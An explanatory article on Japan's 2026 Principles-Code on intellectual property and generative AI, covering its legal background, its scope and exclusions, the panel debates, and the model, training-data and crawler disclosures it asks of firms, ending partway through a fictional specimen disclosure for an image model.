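# Japan's 2026 Principles Code on intellectual property and generative AI

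## What the code is and how it came about

On 25 August 2026 Japan's Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, a cabinet body headed by the prime minister, published a code of conduct for businesses that develop generative AI or offer it to the public. The code, called the "Principles-Code" in English, covers transparency and the protection of intellectual property, and its stated aim is the appropriate use of generative AI. It is not legally binding, and it also applies to foreign operators whose services reach Japan, as Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* reported that day. A National Diet Library notice, Current Awareness Portal's *Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters Publishes Principles-Code* (2026), lists a fourteen-page Japanese text, a provisional English translation and a set of sample disclosures.

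Under Principle 1, a business publishes on its website an outline of its models, their training data, the programs it uses to collect web pages, its arrangements for accountability, and the steps it takes to protect intellectual property.

Principle 2 is for rights holders who have begun or are preparing legal proceedings. They or their lawyers can give the business a web address and ask whether the training data include it.

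Principle 3 lets users ask much the same question. Someone who generates a picture and then finds a similar one on a website can ask about that website if they promise not to use the answer to bring a lawsuit.

The Japanese text is authoritative. The Cabinet Office's English translation, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, carries a disclaimer to that effect and contains errors. Its title repeats the word "protection", and one clause of Principle 2 confuses the two sides of a request. In the English, the "requesting party" names the company that developed a model, whereas the Japanese gives that task to a provider that has received a request and cannot answer it. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code (Provisional Title) (Draft)* of 18 August 2026 contains the Japanese text in nearly final form.

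### Training data, crawlers and robots.txt

The code defines generative AI as any AI built on a model that can produce text, images, programs or similar content. To train such a model, a developer first copies a very large number of examples, such as articles, photographs, drawings and source code, into a dataset. A training program then hides part of an example, has the model predict the missing part, measures the error, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the next prediction is slightly closer. For text, the hidden part is usually the next word. Many developers train image models by adding visual noise to a picture and having the model remove it.

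Training leaves the developer with parameters rather than a searchable archive, although models do sometimes reproduce a training example almost exactly. The Cabinet Office's *Main Opinions Submitted in the Public Comments* (2026), an official summary of responses to an earlier draft of the code, includes the objection that a model does not store its original training data, so tracing an output back to a single web address is meaningless and technically very hard. This is a fair point about models, but it is weaker when applied to developers, who may have kept records of what they collected. A firm with a list of the sites it drew on can look up an address without using the model.

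Much training material comes from the open web, where developers collect it with crawlers. A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages, follows their links and saves their contents. Search engines have relied on crawlers since the 1990s. A website's operator can use robots.txt, a small text file, to name crawlers and indicate which pages each may collect. An operator who doesn't know a crawler's name cannot single it out. The file also cannot enforce its limits, since a crawler obeys them only if its owner built it to. A paywall, by contrast, blocks access until the reader pays or logs in.

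Paywalls and robots.txt don't protect copies that turn up on other sites. The lawyer Kensaku Fukui raised this problem in December 2025 at a meeting of the expert panel that discussed the code, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (10th Meeting)* (2025). He said that pirate sites strip out paywalls and that a check about a year earlier had found robots.txt on almost none of them. A manga publisher can therefore block every crawler from its own site and still have its manga enter a dataset through a pirated copy.

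### What Article 30-4 permits

Copying a work normally requires the owner's consent, and training an AI model involves copying on a huge scale. In Japan, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act removes the need for consent in many such cases. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a chapter on Japan by the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, explains that anyone may exploit a work "in any way", to the extent necessary, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let someone else enjoy them. Reading a novel for the story counts as enjoyment, but extracting statistical patterns from its sentences, as ordinary model training does, does not.

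The exception covers copying, adaptation and even supplying third parties with a dataset that contains copyrighted works. It applies to commercial projects, owners cannot opt out, and the developer need not have had lawful access to the copy it used. In the European Union, by contrast, rights holders can reserve their works against commercial data mining, and the miner must have had lawful access. The United States has a general doctrine of fair use, which has no equivalent in Japanese law.

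However, Article 30-4 stops applying when the copying has an enjoyment purpose as well as an analytical one. Chambers gives the example of additional training of an existing model. A developer who copies certain works to make the model output all or part of those works' creative expression needs permission, even though the technical process may look the same as any other training run.

The article also has a final proviso that withdraws the exception where the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use. The standard example is a database that its owner sells for computer analysis. Someone who copies it for that purpose without paying takes the owner's market. It is partly unsettled which other uses the proviso covers. Chambers expects some clarity from two pending suits against the AI search company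 Perplexity, one by the Yomiuri Shimbun group and the other by the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei jointly.

Article 30-4 does not require lawful access to a work, so it may cover training on a pirated copy. But if a developer knowingly collects training data from a pirate site and the finished system later produces infringing material, a court is more likely to treat the developer as the infringer.

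The official interpretation of the law comes from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government agency responsible for copyright. Its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan", written by a subcommittee of the agency's advisory council, explains how Article 30-4 applies to training and how to judge whether an output infringes. On 31 July 2024 the agency followed it with a practical guide, the *Checklist and Guidance on AI and Copyright* (2024), which lists desirable steps for AI firms and users to lower their risk and for rights holders to preserve and enforce their rights. Both documents only interpret the law. Courts decide actual disputes, and so far they have had few chances to do so.

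### What rights holders cannot find out

A developer that relies on Article 30-4 has no reason to ask the author for permission or sign a licence, so the author has no paperwork showing that the work was used. Chambers finds few publicly known licences for training material in Japan and no settled market practice. In most cases, an illustrator will suspect that a model was trained on her drawings only when she sees an output that looks like them.

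At that point she needs facts that the developer holds, such as whether its crawler visited her site, whether it bought a dataset containing her work, and whether it trained the model further on her drawings in order to reproduce them. Whether the limits on Article 30-4 apply depends on such facts, so a rights holder may have a good claim and no way of knowing it. The same facts matter for outputs, because under Japanese copyright law an infringing output must both resemble the earlier work and derive from it. Anyone can see a resemblance, but the second element, which lawyers call reliance, is much easier to argue for someone who can show that the training data included the site where the work appeared.

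The code mentions two of the ways Japanese civil procedure already offers to obtain such facts: written questions to the opposing party under Article 163 of the Code of Civil Procedure, and an application under Article 221 for an order to produce documents. Some respondents to the consultation added inquiries before a suit and inquiries through bar associations, and argued that existing law was enough. Others answered that a lawsuit takes a good deal of preparation, and that rights holders most need to know about the training data before they sue. The second group has the better case on timing, because the document order, the strongest of these tools, is available only after the claimant has taken on the cost of suing.

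A rights holder's size also affects its bargaining power. At the panel's December meeting, held the day news broke of a deal between Disney and OpenAI, panel member Yohei Sadoshima observed that Japan has no content company as big as Disney and no AI company as big as OpenAI or Google. A studio that can credibly threaten a lawsuit or offer a valuable licence can get its questions answered in negotiation, but an individual artist usually can't. Several respondents said that artists instead delete their posts or close their social media accounts.

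### The AI Promotion Act, soft law and comply or explain

The code's legal background is the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 statute on AI research, development and use. According to the Cabinet Office's *Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies*, the government promulgated the act on 4 June 2025 and brought it fully into force on 1 September. The same page explains that the act aims to promote innovation while dealing with risks, in a context of slow AI adoption in Japan and widespread public unease.

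The act does little directly for intellectual property. Article 3(4), one of its basic principles, mentions copyright infringement among the harms that improper development or use of AI can encourage, and calls for transparency. Under Article 7, businesses are expected to act in line with the basic principles and cooperate with government measures. The act has no penalties and no specific rules on training data, crawlers or answers to rights holders. Koji Okumura, a copyright scholar on the panel, described the code as a way to fill in these abstract provisions by giving businesses examples of what to do under a statute deliberately written without sanctions.

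Lawyers call this kind of code soft law, meaning written rules that an authority expects people to follow but that courts don't enforce and that carry no fines. The European Union's code of practice for AI models is also voluntary, but it is backed by a statute with large fines, and Fukui told the panel that this is why companies sign it. The Japanese code has no comparable statute behind it. Press coverage has sometimes been unclear about whether the code is binding. Jiji Press' *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* correctly describes it as nonbinding, despite the word "require" in the headline.

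The code uses a method called comply or explain, in which a firm either follows each principle or publicly explains why it does not. The drafters borrowed the method from corporate governance, particularly Japan's Stewardship Code, a set of principles for pension funds and other institutional investors. The idea is that one rule will not suit every firm, and that customers, users and rights holders can judge the published reasons for themselves. Fukui described the code as doubly voluntary because firms also choose whether to accept it in the first place.

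### From the first panel meeting to registration

The panel behind the code is the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, an expert body under the Cabinet Office. It met seven times from 4 October 2023 to 22 April 2024 (Akinai, 2026, *Five Companies File on First Day of Generative AI Intellectual Property Code*). The interim report from those meetings emphasised licence agreements between rights holders and developers. The panel then did not meet for eighteen months, during which the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act.

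It reconvened on 24 October 2025. On 12 December the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Secretariat, which drafted the code, presented a first version addressed to AI businesses in general. By 26 December, when the government opened a public consultation, the title and definitions had narrowed to generative AI. The consultation text, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code (Provisional Title) (Draft)* of December 2025, still named the EU's AI Act as one of its models.

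The comment period closed on 26 January 2026. The secretariat counted 2,161 submissions, including repeat filings by the same person or body, and 99 companies and other organisations among the respondents. Some respondents wanted penalties, or wanted the government to keep a service off the market until its operator had given an adequate explanation. Others worried about the effect on start-ups, or thought that a public list of participating firms would amount to regulation in practice. The official summary does not say how many respondents held each view.

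The panel heard from interested groups on 21 and 23 April 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (11th Meeting)* (2026) lists papers for the first hearing from the newspaper publishers' association, the anti-piracy body CODA, the Business Software Alliance and the Japan Intellectual Property Association. The Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (12th Meeting)* (2026) shows that the second hearing included book, magazine and digital publishers, commercial broadcasters, the record industry, the electronics industry association JEITA and the signatories of a joint opinion. The secretariat handed out the consultation draft again at both hearings, which may be why some secondary pages wrongly date it to April 2026.

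A revised text went to the panel on 18 August. The minutes in the Cabinet Office's *Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (13th Meeting)* (2026) show that the secretariat had made several changes in response to the comments. It had removed the reference to the EU's AI Act to avoid misunderstanding about a document that was only soft law. It had added an express statement that the code is not legally binding, and had extended the protection for sensitive information from trade secrets to matters of safety and security. It had also removed an exception for open-source software, which both businesses and rights holders had questioned. The August text also omits the December draft's passage anticipating government incentives for participating firms, a change that the panel did not discuss that day.

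Most of these changes favoured AI businesses, and Yosuke Okada, who spoke for them on the panel, said the new version would be easier to follow. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, doubted that many firms would voluntarily answer questions from someone about to sue, but saw value in a first step because the government can revise soft law quickly as it gains experience. The panel approved the direction of the text without objection and left the remaining wording to its chair, Toshiya Watanabe.

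The code was published a week later. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, announced it at a press conference on 25 August and said its purpose was to create a virtuous circle in which the public can use generative AI safely and without worry, use grows as a result, and growing use drives development. The code's purpose clause has a slightly different emphasis, on reconciling technical progress with proper protection of intellectual property to give both rights holders and users a safe environment.

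The secretariat began accepting registrations from firms on 26 October 2026. Three days earlier, Japan's digital minister, Furukawa, had said the government would monitor the filings and update the code where necessary.

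## Which developers and providers the code covers

The code applies to developers and providers of generative AI, which it calls "generative AI businesses". A firm outside those definitions does not have to accept, publish or answer anything. The secretariat does not review what firms file, so each firm has to decide from the definitions whether the code covers it. The drafters rewrote most of the wording of these definitions between December 2025 and August 2026.

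### Developers, providers and "the public"

In the Cabinet Office's August text, a developer is someone whose role is to build a generative AI system and who has, in substance, offered that system to the public. The definition covers both companies and individuals, whatever their purpose, so a hobbyist who puts a free image generator online is a developer.

A provider is anyone who has offered the public a service that includes a generative AI system, whether the system is built into an app, a product, an existing computer system or a business process. A company that trains a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both a developer and a provider. A company that licenses someone else's model for its photo-editing app is only a provider. A firm that only compiles and sells datasets is neither, even if many models have been trained on its data, because it doesn't build a generative AI system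 or offer one to the public.

Both definitions depend on what counts as "the public", which the Japanese text defines as either unspecified persons or a large number of specified persons. A website open to anyone serves unspecified persons, however few people use it. The members of an association with fifty thousand registered members are a large number of specified persons. A small number of specified persons, such as three named clients, doesn't count as the public, though the code gives no figure for how many is too many to be small.

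The Cabinet Office's English version loses this distinction by describing the public as "unspecified individuals or specific groups", which would seem to include even a team of three. The Cabinet Office's translation of the December draft, *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, has a different error in the same place, "a specified number of people".

### Contractors and researchers

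In principle, the code does not apply to contractors that do only part of the work for a developer or provider. For development, this means a contractor that takes on only part of the process and hands the result to the developer. The listed tasks are developing models or algorithms, collecting or buying data, preparing the data, training and validation. For providers, it means a contractor that does only part of the testing, the connection to other systems, the supply of the system or service, or the support that keeps it running for users.

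Because the code excludes contractors only "in principle", a contractor is still covered if it has in substance offered the system or service to the public. The code has no test for when that is so. Masayuki Watanabe, a lawyer at the Miyake law firm, discusses the point in *Generative AI Intellectual Property Principles-Code* (2026), seminar slides on the August draft. He advises software contractors to make clear in their contracts whether they deliver a product to the client or run a service under their own name.

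Because of the exclusion, rights holders can direct questions under the code only to the company that commissioned the work. If a photographer discovers that a data-collection contractor copied her website, for example, she can question only the developer that hired it. This is reasonable because the developer chooses what to train on, but it works only if the developer knows what its contractor collected.

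The code also excludes anyone who only does research and development and offers nothing to the public. A university would become a developer under the code if it opened an image generator to the public.

It is less clear whether the code covers a laboratory that publishes only a model's parameters for others to download. The December draft would have covered it, because that draft counted the model as part of the "system" and applied to anyone who had offered "all or part" of the system to the public. The August text has neither phrase, so coverage depends on whether publishing parameters amounts to offering a system "in substance". It probably does where anyone can run the model with free software, because very little of the system is then missing.

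### Systems built on a client's own data

An assistant that answers questions from a company's own manuals and files could fall under the code on a strict reading, because the staff of a big company count as a large number of specified persons. The code excludes a system if the supplier specialised it using only data held by one company or individual, and supplies it only to that data holder or to a limited group of people the holder designates.

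The same exclusion is available to a corporate group or an organisation if only the group or its designated circle may use the system, the data comes only from members of the group, and the members who supplied the data have permitted its use. Masayuki Watanabe suggests that group companies put these permissions in writing.

The English version is also misleading here. It describes a developer that uses "only their own data", which would exclude a software company working with a client's files, although such a company is the typical case in the Japanese version.

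The code illustrates the exclusion with an example. Company A offers a general-purpose system to the public. Company B, which has a licence from A, adapts the system to Company C's internal work, using data about C that C provided, and supplies the result to C. B is not a generative AI business as long as the adapted system is set up to generate output based only on C's data. If C then offers the system only to its own customers, for example as a chatbot, C is not a generative AI business either. A is still one, so rights holders can put questions about the general model to A.

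The condition about C's data is hard to apply. Assistants of this kind commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a set of documents for relevant passages and then gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Even if all the passages come from C, the model that writes the answer learned its language and much of its general knowledge from A's training data. Masayuki Watanabe therefore advises firms to check carefully whether such a system meets the condition.

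The condition makes more sense as a test of where the content of the answers comes from. Read literally, it would rule out the code's own example, since B starts from A's general-purpose system. Under the more sensible reading, an assistant would qualify if it answers only from C's documents and declines when they contain no answer, but not if it also writes advertising copy from the model's general knowledge. The code does not specify how reliably the assistant must keep to C's documents.

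### Products for a single industry

A supplier that sells one product to several unrelated companies cannot use the exclusion for a client's own data. Under the code, such a supplier may be a generative AI business even if the product is only for one industry.

In the code's example, Company D offers a general-purpose system to the public. Company E licenses it, builds a version for industry X, and supplies that version to Companies F, G and H in that industry. The Japanese text concludes that E is a generative AI business. The English version omits this conclusion and ends its description of what E does with "Corporation E" in brackets. It marks B and C, the two companies that fall outside the code, the same way, so an English reader could easily conclude that E is outside the code too.

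A company that builds on another developer's AI system has to apply the principles only to what it added. Masayuki Watanabe gives further training data, documents for retrieval and output filters as examples of additions. A company that adapts a general chatbot for law firms by giving it a library of legal commentaries, for example, would have to account for how it obtained the commentaries. If a newspaper asked whether the underlying model trained on its articles, the original developer would have to answer.

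This division is sensible, since E usually cannot know what D trained on. However, the example assumes that D will follow the principles for the general system, and D is free not to accept the code. If D doesn't accept it, E can tell a rights holder that D developed the model, as the code asks of providers who cannot answer themselves, but neither company will account for most of the training data.

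The code states that a firm's duties may be limited to what it added to a model, but only for a product aimed at one industry. A firm that builds a licensed model into a consumer app is in much the same position, and it would be odd to expect more of it than of a firm serving one industry. Masayuki Watanabe's flowchart for deciding whether the code covers a firm includes a note about the same limit and doesn't restrict it to particular industries.

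A supplier to one industry can still fall outside the code if its system is extremely unlikely to generate output that infringes other people's rights. Two kinds of output qualify, and the system must produce them "at an extremely high frequency". The first is output in which nobody could directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work. This wording comes from copyright law, where Japanese courts use a similar test to decide whether a later work adapts an earlier one. The second is output limited to statistics, inferences and similar results that help someone make a decision.

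Masayuki Watanabe thinks that credit scoring, anomaly detection and demand forecasting fit this exclusion well. Many such tools are not generative AI, so the exclusion matters for those that are, such as a scoring tool built on a language model. He thinks the exclusion is much harder to argue for business software that generates text, images or code. He also warns against relying on it if a system could even occasionally generate creative expression.

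In the remaining lettered example, a firm builds a system for industry X using only data from Companies I, J, K and L, all in that industry, and supplies it to those four companies. The firm is not a generative AI business, again provided that the system bases its output only on their data.

Unlike in E's case, everyone who receives the system has contributed data to it. The case therefore resembles B's work for C more than it resembles a forecasting tool, although the drafters placed it among the examples of low-risk systems. Unlike the rule for corporate groups, the example does not require that the four companies have permitted the use of their data. The example would no longer fit if the firm later sold the system to a fifth company that had supplied no data.

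### Firms outside Japan

A developer or provider without a head office or principal office in Japan is subject to the code if it offers its system or service to Japan. The Japanese text adds that this includes, but is not limited to, cases where Japanese nationals can use the service. The December draft had the same clause.

This test is very broad. In Masayuki Watanabe's reading, a service can qualify without a Japanese-language interface or a Japanese subsidiary, and the clause is aimed at firms such as Google and OpenAI. Read literally, it could even cover a service that blocks connections from Japan, if Japanese people living abroad can use it. The drafters very probably did not intend this, but the breadth does little harm because the code carries no penalties.

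The clause addresses a complaint from Japanese industry. According to Masayuki Watanabe's slides, the business federation Keidanren supported the idea behind the code at a meeting on 14 January 2026, but was concerned about the workload and about competition with overseas operators. Rules that applied only to domestic firms would have put those firms at a disadvantage against the foreign companies whose models many of them use. The code formally treats domestic and foreign firms alike, though neither group has to accept it.

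The exclusions also apply to overseas firms. For example, an American software company that adapts a model to one Japanese manufacturer's files, for that manufacturer's use, is in the same position as B.

### The edges the panel questioned

When the expert panel met on 18 August, several members had trouble following the logic of the new exclusions. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Atsushi Okada welcomed the greater flexibility as reassuring for AI businesses, then asked what "limited circle" meant.

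Okada questioned the example of C's chatbot. If "limited circle" just describes people who are not the public, it should mean a small number of specified persons. But the example excludes C when it serves all its customers, and a bank or telephone company may have millions. The phrase must then create a separate exception for policy reasons, and the draft did not explain how far that exception went. Another member, Ueno, took the phrase to mean roughly the same as "specified" persons.

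The secretariat did not define the phrase in its reply. It promised careful explanations in individual cases and agreed to prepare a list of frequently asked questions.

Ueno's reading is the easiest to apply. A bank knows who its customers are, so a chatbot they reach by logging in serves specified persons, however many there are, while one on the bank's open home page serves anyone who visits. Masayuki Watanabe's checklist for customer chatbots suggests a similar approach, since it includes establishing who can use the service and whether there is a login. But Ueno's reading is only an interpretation, and nothing in the code contradicts a looser one.

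Two days after the meeting, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Salesforce, asked the government for a looser one in its *Comments on the Principles-Code (Revised Draft)* (2026). It pointed out that a city hall's chatbot may serve people thinking of moving to the city as well as residents, and that a hospital's may serve patients' families and visitors. Nobody can list these users by name, but they belong to limited categories, and the Alliance saw no greater risk of infringement in serving them. It proposed that the example cover "prospective customers" and name both B and C as outside the code.

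The government did not adopt either suggestion. The version published on 25 August still refers only to customers, and only to C's. This probably makes no difference for B, because the general rule already lets a supplier serve the data holder and the circle it designates. The refusal matters more for prospective customers. Almost anyone could be a prospective customer of a shop or a prospective resident of a city, so the addition would have extended the "limited circle" to the general public. The Alliance has a fair point about risk, since a chatbot that answers only from a hospital's own leaflets is unlikely to reproduce someone's manga. That would be a reason to exclude such chatbots because they are low-risk, regardless of who uses them.

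The code does not allow this, because its low-risk exclusion applies only to systems for a particular industry. Okada and Ueno both asked why. Ueno argued that if a service hardly ever generates infringing output, it should not matter whether its users come from one industry or the general public. The secretariat explained more than once that a service for one industry can still be a service to the public, which did not answer Ueno's question. It did confirm that the restriction to a particular industry applies to the whole item.

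A third member, Takenaka, was satisfied with the new text and supported it. Takenaka had worried that the code would cover data for "physical AI", meaning AI that operates robots and other machines, even though such data carry little risk of copyright infringement. The electronics industry association JEITA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association had raised the same concern in the consultation.

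But a robot need not belong to one industry, and Tamura, also a member, suggested moving the exclusion out of the passage on particular industries so that it would cover robotics in general. The secretariat answered that it expected companies to develop physical AI industry by industry. It also said that it had defined the category of low-risk output quite broadly and wanted to stop firms from using it to avoid the code. Tamura replied that innovation toward more general systems would be desirable, but did not insist on the change. The secretariat said it would keep the suggestion in mind for later revisions.

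The better of the secretariat's two reasons is its worry that firms would escape the code. Most of what a general chatbot writes does not resemble any particular work, so its operator could claim that it produces harmless output at an extremely high frequency. Without the restriction, the exclusion might exempt the services that rights holders complain about most. But E, which is supposed to be covered, could make the same claim about its product for industry X. The two provisions are compatible only if the low-risk exclusion is limited to systems designed to produce something other than creative expression, as Masayuki Watanabe's examples of scores and forecasts suggest. On that reading, Tamura was also right, because the exclusion would cover a general-purpose robot controller but not a general chatbot, without needing to mention industries.

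### How the scope changed after December

| Subject | December 2025 draft | August 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors doing part of the work | No separate exclusion | Outside in principle |
| System specialised on one client's data | Outside if only the client uses it | Outside if only the client or its designated circle uses it |
| System specialised on a group's data | No rule | Outside on similar terms, if the members permit the use |
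| Low-risk system for one industry | No rule | Outside |
| Overseas firm serving Japan | Covered | Covered |
| Firm using open-source software | Could publish licence details in place of some answers | No special treatment |

The change for contractors is larger than it looks in the table. The Cabinet Office's December draft defined developers and providers by lists of tasks, from data collection and training to testing and user support. The drafters later removed those lists from the definitions and used them, almost word for word, to describe the contractors the code excludes.

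The August version of the exclusion for a client's data is narrower than the December version in one respect, because it requires the supplier to use "only" that data. A supplier that mixes in other material can no longer rely on this exclusion, although it may still be outside the code if it serves too few people to count as offering the system to the public.

The changes met much of what businesses had asked for. Masayuki Watanabe's summary of the consultation lists requests to exclude systems that only return the results of business processing, systems used in closed environments, and services for a single corporate client. The August text at least partly addresses each request, but it has no exemption for small firms. The December draft had listed the treatment of start-ups as a question still to be considered. Under the August text, a two-person start-up with a public image generator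 is subject to the same three principles as a multinational.

The Business Software Alliance welcomed what it called a substantial narrowing of the scope, from business activity in general to the particular situations where intellectual property is at risk. The Alliance has an interest in the scope because, according to the comment it filed in January, it represents companies whose AI and other software support the operations of other businesses. It was wrong, though, to include services offered only to businesses among the activities that the new text excluded. The code has no such general exclusion, and it covers E, which sells only to companies.

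The deleted exception for open-source software would have helped firms that build on components they did not make. For example, a Japanese company might download a freely available model and train it further on its own data. If a newspaper then asked whether the training data included its website, the company could check the data it added but might have no record of what the original developer used.

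The December draft would have made an exception for a firm that did its own training and used open-source software for all or part of its business. If using that software made a disclosure difficult, the firm could have disclosed that it used the software and given details of the licence instead. This would have replaced the missing items under Principle 1 and the answers to rights holders and users under Principles 2 and 3.

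The secretariat removed the exception after objections from both businesses and rights holders. It did not set out their arguments, but the exception had clear weaknesses. AI developers use open-source software so widely that the only real limit was the requirement that the software cause the difficulty, which outsiders could not check. The newspaper would have learned nothing about its articles from a software licence, which sets the terms for using and sharing the software. The exception also favoured firms that built on open models over those that licensed closed ones, although both may know equally little about the original training data.

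Firms also lost little when it disappeared. If a company cannot find out what an open model's developer used, it can give that as its reason for not answering, which comply or explain is meant to allow. If its product is for one industry and builds on a general-purpose system, as E's does, it only has to account for what it added. In either case, the newspaper still gets no answer unless the model's original developer has accepted the code.

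## What firms are asked to publish about models and training data

Principle 1 covers transparency and the protection of intellectual property. A firm that accepts the code publishes an outline of both on its corporate website or an equivalent site, where anyone can read it without giving a reason.

The December draft required the firm to both manage and operate that site, but the Cabinet Office's August text requires only one or the other. This may help open-source developers, who said in the consultation that they usually document their models on shared hosting platforms.

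Most entries in Principle 1's list have only a short heading, a few examples in brackets and the word "etc." For the level of detail, the code refers firms to specimen answers written by the secretariat. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat told the panel on 18 August that these specimens are also the "reference form" the code promises. Firms therefore have no other official guide to how much to write.

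The Cabinet Office's English translation of the sample answers, *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, is out of date. Its introduction still offers them to people preparing comments for the public consultation, and the translation lacks an August addition to the data item. The answers below come from the Cabinet Office's August version in Japanese.

### The model

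A firm first gives the model's name and version ("○○ Ver2.1" in the specimen, with circles as placeholders), then its release date, past versions and revisions. The specimen lists one release date and one later fix. A service may replace its model several times a year, and a later version may have had different training data, so an illustrator who finds a suspicious picture from last spring needs to know which version was running then.

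The next item is architecture and design specifications. A model's architecture is the general plan of its calculations, such as how many stages they have and how each stage passes its results to the next. The sample answer is "Transformer architecture", the design behind most large language models. In the consultation, one respondent wanted the code to include confirmation that a broad label such as "Transformer-based" or "diffusion model" (an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures) would be enough. The code does not include this confirmation, but the sample answer is no more detailed than those labels.

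The same item covers licences. If a developer used another company's technology to build its model, it names that company in the specimen answer. The secretariat also wrote an alternative for a firm that cannot name the company. The firm states that it has a licence agreement with a third party but withholds the name because of a confidentiality clause and because the matter is central to its business. This is the only worked example of an explanation in the specimens, although according to their introduction they include examples for "some items". Koji Okumura pointed this out on 18 August and asked for more. The secretariat replied that it could not easily add any right away but would keep the request in mind for its planned list of FAQs.

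The firm also lists the hardware, software and licences needed to use the model. The specimen gives a minimum memory size for the graphics processor, a minimum software version and an open-source licence. This information is mainly for people who run a model on their own machines, and it has little to do with copyright. Under terms of use, the specimen gives a link and lists breaking the law as the one prohibited use.

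The longest sample answer describes the training process of a language model that learned to predict the next word from a corpus of several trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then trained it further on data about which answers people prefer, so that its responses would fit human values and intentions.

That paragraph would be true of almost any current chatbot. A rights holder would learn more if the firm stated whether it had trained the model further on a particular artist's or publisher's works, which Article 30-4 does not always permit. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation, one respondent proposed that firms offering models built to imitate a particular style should disclose whether the rights holders had agreed. The drafters did not add this proposal.

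### Training data and retrieval data

The data item covers the data a firm used for training and for validation, which is testing a model on examples kept out of its training. The firm describes the types of data, any private datasets it crawled from the web or obtained from others, any public datasets, and any data it collected by other means. It also discloses whether it used synthetic (program-generated) data, and why.

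The specimen answers are very short:

- types of data: text, images, audio and video
- web crawling: carried out
- private datasets: acquired under a licence agreement
- public datasets: the "○○ structured dataset"
- data from other sources: acquired from data provider "△△"
- synthetic data: used, to strengthen safety

The specimen has placeholders for the names of the public dataset and the data provider but none for the licensed private dataset, so a firm can follow it without disclosing whose works it licensed. The entry for web crawling, probably the source that worries rights holders most, is a single word in Japanese.

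Some respondents to the consultation complained that the phrase "matters related to data" was vague and that nobody could identify a dataset from the specimens. They wanted the names of datasets and of the companies that supplied them. The August specimens for these entries are still the same as those the secretariat wrote for the consultation.

The drafters accepted a request to include data for retrieval-augmented generation, meaning the documents that a system searches to answer a user's question. This matters to newspapers because an AI search service can find an article too recent to be in the model's training data and summarise it for a reader who then never visits the newspaper's site. It also matters to providers that license someone else's model, since the documents they add for retrieval may be the only data they have to account for.

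The August text mentions retrieval only in brackets after "types of data", and the sample disclosure still lists only text, images, audio and video. If a firm copied that list, a newspaper could not tell whether its articles were used for training, retrieval or both. A separate line for retrieval data would be better.

### Crawlers

The firm gives each crawler's name or identifier, purpose and period of collection. It also discloses whether it used third-party crawlers and, if so, names them. The sample disclosure gives the purpose as "collecting data to improve models" and lists two of the firm's own crawlers and two third-party crawlers, each collecting continuously since a stated date.

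The crawler details are the most useful part of the outline for someone who runs a website. A photographer who knows a crawler's name can block it in robots.txt and search her server's access logs for past visits. If the crawler downloaded her gallery during the collection period, she has a concrete reason to question the firm. However, her logs may not go back far enough, and a visit shows only that the crawler collected the pages, since the developer may have filtered them out before training.

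Third-party crawlers matter because developers often use web archives that others have compiled. Common Crawl, for example, is a non-profit that crawls the web and lets anyone download the results. Blocking a developer's own crawler does not keep a site out of such an archive. The site's owner has to know about the archive's crawler and block it too, and doing so does not remove copies already collected.

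One respondent to the consultation wanted to delete the request for crawler names, arguing that it would restrict the analysis that Article 30-4 permits. Another objected that website operators would learn who had collected what, and that confidential information might then spread. Others answered that operators and the companies that manage automated traffic for them need the names to tell crawlers apart.

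The case for publishing crawlers' names is stronger. A crawler that identifies itself honestly already gives its name to every server it visits, so website operators can see it in their logs. Publication also tells them which company runs the crawler, and alerts them to crawlers that have not yet visited their sites. A published name makes it easier for a website to refuse the crawler, which it could do anyway once it noticed the visits, but does not stop the firm from analysing anything. The other half of Principle 1 covers whether the crawler obeys the refusal.

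The specimen's purpose entry could be more helpful, because it gives "collecting data to improve models" as the purpose of all four crawlers. Many publishers want search engines to find their pages but do not want AI developers to train on them. To act on that, they need to know which crawler does which job.

### Accountability

Under the accountability item, the firm outlines what it has done so that decisions about the system's development, supply to customers or use can be traced afterwards, as far as this is technically possible and reasonable. Examples include improving traceability, naming the people responsible, dividing responsibility among those involved, dealing with stakeholders and keeping documents.

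Some businesses took this as a request to publish internal approval documents and minutes of client meetings, and objected that these are nearly always trade secrets. The sample answers suggest that firms are expected to disclose much less. In these, the firm says that it records its model evaluations continuously and keeps the logs for a period set by company rules. Its chief AI officer is responsible for the work of a certain team. The firm sets out by contract how responsibility is divided with rights holders and users, and confirms that they agree. It only refers to its internal rules on stakeholders and documentation.

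Readers learn that the rules exist but do not see them. The entry on responsible persons is somewhat useful in practice, because complainants can see which office to write to. The rest may help later, since a court can order a firm to produce only documents it has kept. One respondent suggested that firms also disclose how and how often they record training and validation data, and how long they keep the records. That would have made the item more relevant to copyright disputes, but the drafters did not change the item.

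### A specimen disclosure for an image model

The secretariat's training example describes a language model. The table below describes K-Image, an image generator from a fictional company called K, in the same detail.

| Item | K's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Name and history | K-Image 2.1, released 1 June 2026; version 2.0 released 10 November 2025 |
| Architecture | Diffusion model |
| Licences | K licenses the component that interprets prompts from another company; a confidentiality clause prevents K from naming it |
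| Requirements for use | A web browser |
| Terms of use | For illustration and design; no unlawful use (link) |
| Training process | The model learned to remove noise from captioned images; K then trained it further on images that reviewers preferred |
| Types of data | Images and text; no retrieval data |
| Web crawling | Yes |
| Private datasets | Photographs under a licence agreement |
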